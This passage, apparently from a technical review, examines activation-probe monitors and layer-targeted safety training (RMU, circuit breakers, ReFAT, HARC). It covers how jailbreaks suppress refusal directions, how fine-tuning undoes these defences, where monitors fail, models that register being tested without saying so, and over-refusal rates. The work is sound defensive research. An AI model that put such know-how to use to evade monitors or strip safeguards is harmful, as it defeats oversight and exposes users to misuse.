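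The number of harmless examples also limits how low a threshold's error rate can reliably go. To be 95 percent confident that the rate of false alarms is at most $\alpha$, the operator needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. A 5 percent limit requires 59, and a 10 percent limit requires 29. In one of Gao's tests only 23 were available, so the procedure set no threshold at all. A limit of 0.05 percent, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, would require 5,990. Large providers have that much traffic, but many academic test sets do not.

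None of Gao's four settings met the standard for an alarm. The two simpler tasks reached the middle level, and the two agent tasks reached only the lowest. Probes clearly improved detection at low false-alarm rates in the two simpler tasks, so Gao does not conclude that such monitors generally fail. The audit used its own probes, so it does not test the systems at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Still, its results mean that the high AUCs reported for middle layers, or for a model's first loop, are not enough to show that a filter there would work in a product.

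### Monitors in production

Despite these difficulties, several developers now use monitors that read a model's states. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in versions of Gemini available to the public. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system. A reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people handle the later stages. ("Layer" here means a stage of monitoring and not a layer of the network.)

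OpenAI's monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the Gemini and Claude probes described above detect misuse by users. A classifier that looks only for harmful requests would miss an agent doing something unauthorised during a legitimate task.

According to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people or programs that read only the text may miss more. This could make such monitors more important. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

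Some of Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to turn an internal state into a written description, and another learns to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of its information. When the researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it.

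A linear probe detects only the category it was trained on, while a written description can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label. But the training doesn't require descriptions to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, and a misleading description could still help to rebuild the state. According to Lindsey, monitors that read activations are not yet reliable enough to be Anthropic's main line of defence. They serve as an additional check that can catch what text-based monitoring misses. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

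### When the model under the probe changes

A probe is tied to one version of one model because its weights apply to particular positions in that model's hidden states. If an update changes a state by $\Delta$, the probe's score changes by $w \cdot \Delta$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, even if the model's answer stays the same. A classifier that takes text as input can keep working when the provider replaces the model it monitors.

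A small shift in scores can matter a great deal at the thresholds these systems use. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.29 then flags 0.05 percent of them. If an update raises the scores of all requests, harmful and harmless, by 0.5, the AUC does not change, but the same threshold now flags 0.26 percent of harmless requests, five times as many. In a cascade, the second classifier would have to check the extra alarms and would use more compute. A downward shift would let more attacks through without any visible sign.

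Gao treats this loss of accuracy after model updates as separate from calibration on fixed data. The remedy is to run labelled examples through the new model, refit the probe and reset the threshold on harmless traffic. Refitting is the easiest of these steps. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their training exchanges for the probe, and found it faster to recompute the model's states during training than to store them.

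Removing the layers above a single-layer probe doesn't affect it, but removing a layer below it changes its input. Removing any layer would affect Anthropic's probe, because it is trained on all the layers and has weights for states that the shortened model would never compute. Replacing those states with zeros would remove their contribution from every score, so the operator would have to train a new probe on the remaining layers.

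With early exit, some tokens in a text may stop at layer 14 while others continue to the top, so a probe at layer 22 has states only for the second group. The probe's average then covers only the tokens that were hard to predict, which may not be the ones that reveal harm. FlexiDepth avoids this problem for probes in its lower half, where it never skips a layer. Self-speculative decoding with an exact check is also less of a problem because the full model processes every token it accepts, but the monitor should ignore rejected tokens.

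In a recurrent-depth model, every loop produces a state of the same size, so software could apply a probe trained after four loops to the state after two without raising an error, but the scores might be wrong. Azizi and colleagues fitted a new probe to each loop of Ouro, so their results do not show that one probe works at every depth. An operator who lets the loop count vary could attach the probe after the first loop, which every request completes, or train a separate probe and threshold for each possible stopping point.

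## Defences trained at chosen layers

Ordinary safety training is based on the text a model produces after its last layer. Some defences instead train the model's hidden states at layers the developer chooses. These defences can make the full model much harder to misuse, but a system that takes hidden states from a different layer may get little of the benefit.

Such a defence depends on both the layer where the training objective measures the hidden state and the range of layers whose weights may change. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the two separately in its version of RMU, the oldest of the defences described here. An objective measured at layer 20 can change the weights of any layer up to 20, because gradients flow backwards from it. It cannot change the weights of later layers, though it does change their inputs.

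### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) together with a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. RMU does not teach a model to refuse. It tries to make the model unable to answer, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\ell(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\ell(x_r) - h^0_\ell(x_r)\rVert^2$$

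Here $h_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ in the new model, $h^0_\ell$ is the state at that layer in the original, and $u$ is a random vector of length 1. The first term pushes the states for hazardous text $x_f$ towards one meaningless vector, $c\,u$. The second keeps the states for ordinary text $x_r$ close to their values in the original model.

The researchers searched from the third layer to the last and chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They changed only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two below it, which saved memory. An early layer also has the advantage that every layer above it computes from the scrambled state.

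An early version of the method steered the model's states towards those it had when a prompt called it a novice. This lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. The researchers found that the effect came from making the states very large, whatever their direction, so RMU uses a random direction and performs about as well.

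Linear probes at every layer of the altered models did little better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge was gone. But Zephyr's layers below 5 kept their original weights, so unlearning cannot explain the low scores there. The model may not have computed an answer by that depth. Fine-tuning is a harder test, and it restored the cybersecurity knowledge in Mistral-7B, Zephyr's base model. The researchers designed the method for models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface.

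RMU is also imprecise. When the researchers used it to remove knowledge of law, accuracy on jurisprudence questions, which it was supposed to leave alone, fell from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. Part of the reason, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), is that RMU reacts strongly to keywords and, once one appears, distorts the states of all later tokens in the prompt. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that selective removal is harder when the harmless text comes from the same field as the hazardous text, because both activate much the same representations. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) removes more hazardous knowledge than RMU and keeps slightly more general knowledge.

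### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, adapted the idea to harmful answers in general. Their objective needs no random vector. It turns the state for harmful text to a right angle with the original state:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\ell, h^0_\ell)\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_\ell - h^0_\ell\rVert$$

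The retain loss applies to ordinary conversations. Nearly all the weight is on the rerouting loss early in training, and the two losses are weighted equally by the end.

Llama-3-8B refuses most harmful requests, so it rarely enters the states that the method is meant to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, and added refusals to the data for which the model's states should stay the same. With the requests left in, the average success rate of six attacks was 5.8 percent instead of 2.5 percent. Without the added refusals, it was 0.6 percent, but the model's score for ordinary conversation fell from 8.0 to 7.7 out of 10.

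The method computes its losses at layers 10 and 20 of 32 and puts add-on weights in layers 0 to 20. Its settings were chosen by testing them on a separate set of attacks, not from evidence about where the model recognises harm. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

Circuit breakers cut harmful compliance from 38.1 to 3.8 percent in Llama-3-8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent in Mistral-7B, averaged over nine attacks and harmful requests sent without an attack. The largest gains came against attacks that ordinary refusal training handles worst. When the attacker wrote the opening of Llama's answer, for example, the attack's success rate fell from 84.9 to 3.3 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. A model with circuit breakers often starts a harmful answer that turns into meaningless text partway through, instead of declining politely.

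Later tests were less favourable. Zou and colleagues reported that one of the original attacks, which adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt, succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against Llama. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100 percent success rate after a few simple changes to this kind of attack. These attacks require access to the model's weights, so the result matters most for openly released models.

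Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on newer models to compare them with their own method, HARC. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of answers under four jailbreaks fell from 0.430 to 0.120 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.632 to 0.509 in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen figure comes from a longer training run, and trying layers 9 and 24 did not help.

### Refusal-feature adversarial training

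If removing one direction stops a model from refusing, a developer can remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) call this method ReFAT in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They argue that many jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. When they reset the states of successfully jailbroken prompts to their normal value along that direction, four kinds of attack largely stopped working.

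Every four training steps, the method runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and computes the difference between their mean states at each layer. For about half of the harmful training prompts, it then removes that direction from the states in layers 8 to 32 of Llama-3-8B while the model learns to produce a refusal. The model has to learn to refuse using other differences between harmful and harmless states. After training, the model runs without this removal.

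Yu and colleagues tried removing the direction from all layers and from the last 75, 50 or 25 percent. Training was most stable with the last 75 and 50 percent. The loss applies only to the final text, so the chosen layers determine where training removes the direction but don't require the model to have a refusal ready at any particular layer.

| Llama-3-8B | Refusal direction removed | Token-search attack (GCG) | Rewritten requests (PAIR) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General knowledge |
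|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 97.6% | 65.2% |

The first column of results favours ReFAT, which was trained against exactly that intervention. The two prompt attacks are a fairer test, and ReFAT clearly beats ordinary refusal training on the same data there. Latent adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change to the hidden states at every step, does better than ReFAT on one attack and worse on the other. ReFAT's main advantage over it is that it uses less compute. ReFAT needs 1.5 times as many forward passes as normal fine-tuning, while latent adversarial training needs about eleven times as many forward and backward passes.

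Some attacks still succeeded when they pushed the model into answering in another language or in slang. These failures fit the way the defence works, because Yu and colleagues computed the direction from English prompts, which such answers don't resemble.

### HARC's objective

Chua and colleagues designed HARC (harmfulness and refusal coupling) around the finding that a jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal stays high, or the reverse. HARC trains both signals to be strong on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones. At each chosen layer, $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the state at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction. Similarly, $p_{\text{ref}}$ compares the state at the end of the chat template with the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

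$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

If a harmful prompt has a harmfulness cosine of 0.6 and a refusal cosine of 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. A matching pair of losses uses the average state over the first 32 tokens of the response, with directions computed from responses. This pair is meant to catch attacks where the harm is disguised in the prompt but evident in the response.

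Two further terms act on the model's output. One trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. The other penalises changes to the model's predicted probabilities on harmless prompts, and has ten times the weight of any other term.

The name "coupling" slightly overstates what this objective does. The loss raises the harmfulness and refusal signals separately whenever the prompt is labelled "harmful", and no term makes refusal depend on the harmfulness signal. The two may still become linked, because training uses the same small set of add-on weights to raise both.

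HARC selects its own layers. If $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt, and $v'_h$ and $v'_r$ those in the response, each layer's score is

$$\big(1-|\cos(v_h, v_r)|\big)\,\big(1-|\cos(v'_h, v'_r)|\big)\,|\cos(v_h, v'_h)|\,|\cos(v_r, v'_r)|$$

HARC gives a layer a high score if harmfulness and refusal point in different directions, while each keeps a similar direction from prompt to response. With cosines of 0.1 and 0.3 between harmfulness and refusal, and 0.8 and 0.7 between prompt and response, the score is 0.35. If all four cosines are 0.9, the score is 0.008. Training begins with the two highest-scoring layers and increases to four. HARC is a late-layer defence, since the final four were layers 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

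After training, the cosine between the two prompt directions in Llama peaked at layer 27 and stayed high up to layer 31, but had barely changed below layer 25. Chua and colleagues attribute this to gradients not reaching positions that the loss never penalised. That explanation is unlikely, because gradients from layer 25 reach every layer below it, and the 84 million trainable weights the paper reports are the number needed for add-on weights in all 32 layers. The lower layers were therefore free to change, and the cosine only partly measures whether they did.

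### HARC's results

The table compares HARC with several other methods under four jailbreaks, which rewrite the request, argue for it, place it inside a story or hide it in computer code. The capability score is the average of five tests. RepBend, like circuit breakers, pushes the model's internal states for harmful text away from their original values, but it does so over a wide band of layers.

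| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Capability | Qwen2.5-7B: harmfulness | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 0.109 | 0.668 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 0.714 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.647 | 0.257 | 0.339 | 0.630 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 0.488 | 0.645 | 0.324 | 0.165 | 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.113 | 0.666 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.701 |
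| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.878 | 0.551 | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.462 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.670 | 0.133 | 0.026 | 0.717 |
| HARC followed by DPO | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.660 | 0.260 | 0.057 | 0.711 |

HARC offers the best balance between reducing harmfulness and avoiding over-refusal in this comparison, especially on Qwen. On Llama, it beats circuit breakers slightly on harmfulness and more clearly on over-refusal. But on a second set of harmless prompts, Llama refused 5.4 percent with circuit breakers and 8.1 percent with HARC. Adding DPO helped Llama but made Qwen's answers to jailbreaks more harmful.

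The paper calls its harmfulness figures attack success rates, but its appendix defines them as a judge's average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A figure of 0.29 therefore doesn't mean that 29 percent of attacks worked. HARC's figures are all whole hundredths, unlike those of most other methods, which could be due to rounding or a different way of scoring.

In ablations, the coupling losses reduced both Llama's harmfulness and its refusals of harmless prompts. Trained with only the two output terms, Llama scored 0.233 for harmfulness on three of the attacks and refused 6.5 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. With the full method, it scored 0.120 and refused 3.5 percent. Coupling at the prompt alone matched the full method on harmfulness, with 3.9 percent of the harmless prompts refused. In Qwen, coupling at the prompt alone did slightly better than the full method on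 harmfulness. The main benefit of adding the response positions was therefore a small reduction in over-refusal.

Hiding the request in code remained the most effective attack. HARC lowered the attack's score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama, because these prompts barely activate either direction.

Average harmfulness fell from 0.618 to 0.064 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and from 0.523 to 0.148 in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. On the second set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 2.0 to 7.4 percent in Llama and from 2.7 to 14.8 percent in Qwen, although Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal at this size as close to the original level.

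### A defence at layer 20 and three readouts

Suppose a developer adds a circuit breaker at layer 20 of a 32-layer model and trains only the weights of layers 18 to 20. Three systems use the model, one at each of layers 10, 20 and 32. For simplicity, each state has two numbers. For a certain harmful passage, the original model's state is (4, 1) at layer 10, and layers 11 to 20 add (2, 1), which gives (6, 2) at layer 20. After training, the same layers add (−6, 5), which gives (−2, 6). The dot product of the old and new states at layer 20 is −12 + 12 = 0, so the rerouting loss is at its minimum.

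At layer 10 the state is still (4, 1). The architecture implies that a system that writes text from this layer gets no protection from the circuit breaker, and that a probe there works exactly as before. If the developer had let layers 0 to 20 change, as Zou and colleagues did, the state at layer 10 might also have changed, but a loss at layer 20 would not require it to.

An early exit at layer 20 would probably produce nonsense, because its output module has never received states altered by the defence. A probe at that layer may stop working. For example, a probe that blocks any state whose first number is above 3 would catch the passage at (6, 2) before the defence is installed, but miss it at (−2, 6) afterwards. The operator would then have to fit a new probe. Zou and colleagues measured large changes in the states at the layers they trained, but the effects on early exits and probes described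 here are inferred.

The effect on a search engine that reads layer 20 depends on which model encoded its index. If the old model encoded it, a harmful query at (−2, 6) has a cosine of 0 with a matching passage at (6, 2), and the engine won't find the passage. If the operator re-encodes the whole collection with the new model, the passage may also move to (−2, 6) and match the query perfectly, because the loss compares each state only with its own earlier version and doesn't keep harmful texts apart from one another. These effects are also inferred.

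At layer 32, the top twelve layers have their original weights but receive (−2, 6) instead of (6, 2), and the answer breaks down. This is the only one of the three readouts where researchers have measured the text that circuit breakers produce.

### What each defence leaves at other depths

The same reasoning applies to the four real defences. The table shows whether each answer was measured or inferred. None of the four papers tests text decoded from an intermediate layer of these models.

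| Defence | Below the trained layers | At the trained layers | Final text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, loss at layer 7 of 32 | No change below layer 5, where the weights are the original ones (inferred, but certain) | States for hazardous text become very large (measured) | Near-chance answers to hazardous questions (measured) | Hazardous texts get similar vectors (inferred) |
| Circuit breakers, losses at layers 10 and 20 of 32 | States at layer 5 hardly change (measured) | States for harmful text turn away from the originals (measured) | Far fewer harmful answers (measured) | Harmful texts no longer match old vectors but may match each other (inferred) |
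| ReFAT, direction removed in layers 8–32, loss on the text | Nothing requires a refusal to be ready (inferred) | The same (inferred) | Fewer harmful answers (measured) | Little reason for search results to change (inferred) |
| HARC, losses at layers 25–28 of 32 and on the text | Angle between the two directions hardly changes (measured) | The two directions align (measured) | Fewer harmful answers (measured) | A stronger harm signal, but no refusal (inferred) |

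RMU should work best under early stopping, because a Zephyr model stopped at layer 16 would still run all the altered layers, and the layers that run after them would have to work from scrambled states. HARC should work worst, because a Llama model stopped at the same layer would run none of the band where HARC measures its coupling losses. A model that learns to skip some of its upper layers, like FlexiDepth, might also skip that band for some tokens.

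The embedding column assumes the developer uses the defended model unchanged. Contrastive training for search would change the states again and could undo the defence's effect. Without that training, if RMU moved every hazardous text near the same large vector, a hazardous query would match all the hazardous passages about equally well. A search engine would then find some hazardous passage more easily, but have more trouble picking the right one.

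An image generator that read a 32-layer Llama a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up would use layers 8, 16 and 24, all below HARC's band. Layers 16 and 24 are above the first layer that circuit breakers train. With that defence, a generator trained on the original model's states would receive unfamiliar vectors for harmful descriptions. SafeText has a similar effect, and it also turns the vectors for unsafe prompts to a right angle from their original direction. A generator trained from the start with the defended model could learn to produce images from the new vectors.

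### One layer or several

Training a defence at a single layer takes few resources. RMU needs to store and update only three layers, which made it practical for a 34-billion-parameter model. Using several layers need not take much more compute, since one forward pass provides the states of all of them. Circuit breakers, which used two layers, trained in 20 minutes. Finding the right layers for each new model takes more work, and HARC's score automates that step.

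The effect of the number of layers on over-refusal is harder to judge, because no two of these methods differ only in that number. With RepBend, which has the widest band, Llama refused 88 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts and Qwen refused all of them. With HARC, which used four layers, the refusal rate was about 3 percent. But RepBend has a different objective, and Chua and colleagues had to write their own version of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies RMU to layers 10 to 15, so RMU could be compared directly at one layer and at six.

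A defence that reaches down to early layers is likely to cause over-refusal, because a state at layer 5 may not yet distinguish a request to attack a computer from a request to defend one. If it doesn't, training the model to refuse at that layer can only teach it to refuse both. Results from random-loop training in recurrent-depth models are consistent with this, since Ouro still refused more than half of the harmless prompts at one loop.

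The main argument for training several layers is redundancy, which can mean having backups within the full model or having backups that still work when some layers don't run. ReFAT builds a backup within the full model, so that refusal no longer depends on one direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by training new refusal mechanisms while disabling every one found so far. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests an easier way. In a one-billion-parameter model, training on refusals with varied openings, rather than many versions of "I cannot", could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. These methods protect against edits and jailbreaks, but they don't help a shortened model if every backup forms in the layers that no longer run.

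A shortened model needs redundancy in depth, so training has to check the output at each layer a system might use. Random-loop training does this for loops, and layer-wise PPO does it for one image-encoder layer at a time. None of the four defences here does it for a conventional language model. Freezing a band of safety layers protects their weights but not the text the model would generate from them, so it isn't a substitute.

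A wider defence may also be harder to undo. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the defended Llama models on harmful examples, HARC's protection was gone after about 160 examples, roughly as many as for plain refusal training. Circuit breakers still gave partial protection until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute both HARC's weakness and how little it damages capability to the narrow part of the hidden state that it changes.

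### Whether external filters make depth less important

An operator might argue that the choice of layer doesn't matter if a separate filter checks the traffic. A classifier that checks the user's request works the same way whichever layer the product uses, and one that checks the answer can catch harmful text from an early exit as easily as from the last layer.

The circuit-breaker paper offers some support for this reply. Zou and colleagues trained small probes on the same data and stopped the answer whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the threshold so that the probes refused ordinary requests about as often as circuit breakers did. Over four attacks and plain requests, harmful compliance in Mistral-7B averaged 14.3 percent with the better probe, 11.2 percent with circuit breakers and 80.6 percent in the original model. In Llama-3-8B the figures were 6.8, 3.1 and 32.6 percent, in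 the same order. Most of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model's states throughout the answer, and changing them added less. However, the attackers did not know about the probes, so the test was easier for the probes than it would be in practice. Such monitoring now takes little compute for hosted models that use a cascade of a probe and a larger classifier.

The reply is largely right for a company that runs its own model behind its own interface, where the layer at which a defence acts is mainly an engineering question. The reply is weaker in two other cases. A filter that checks answers has no text to check when the model outputs a search vector or a set of states for an image generator. And an openly released model comes without the developer's filters, so any protection it has must be in the weights.

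Internal defences do not work well against a determined user of an open model either. A few hundred examples were enough to undo HARC and circuit breakers, and fine-tuning brought back what RMU had removed. These defences may be more useful where nobody intends harm, such as when a developer removes layers from an open model to fit it on a phone and adds no filter. Whether the defence still works then depends on whether the developer kept its layers.
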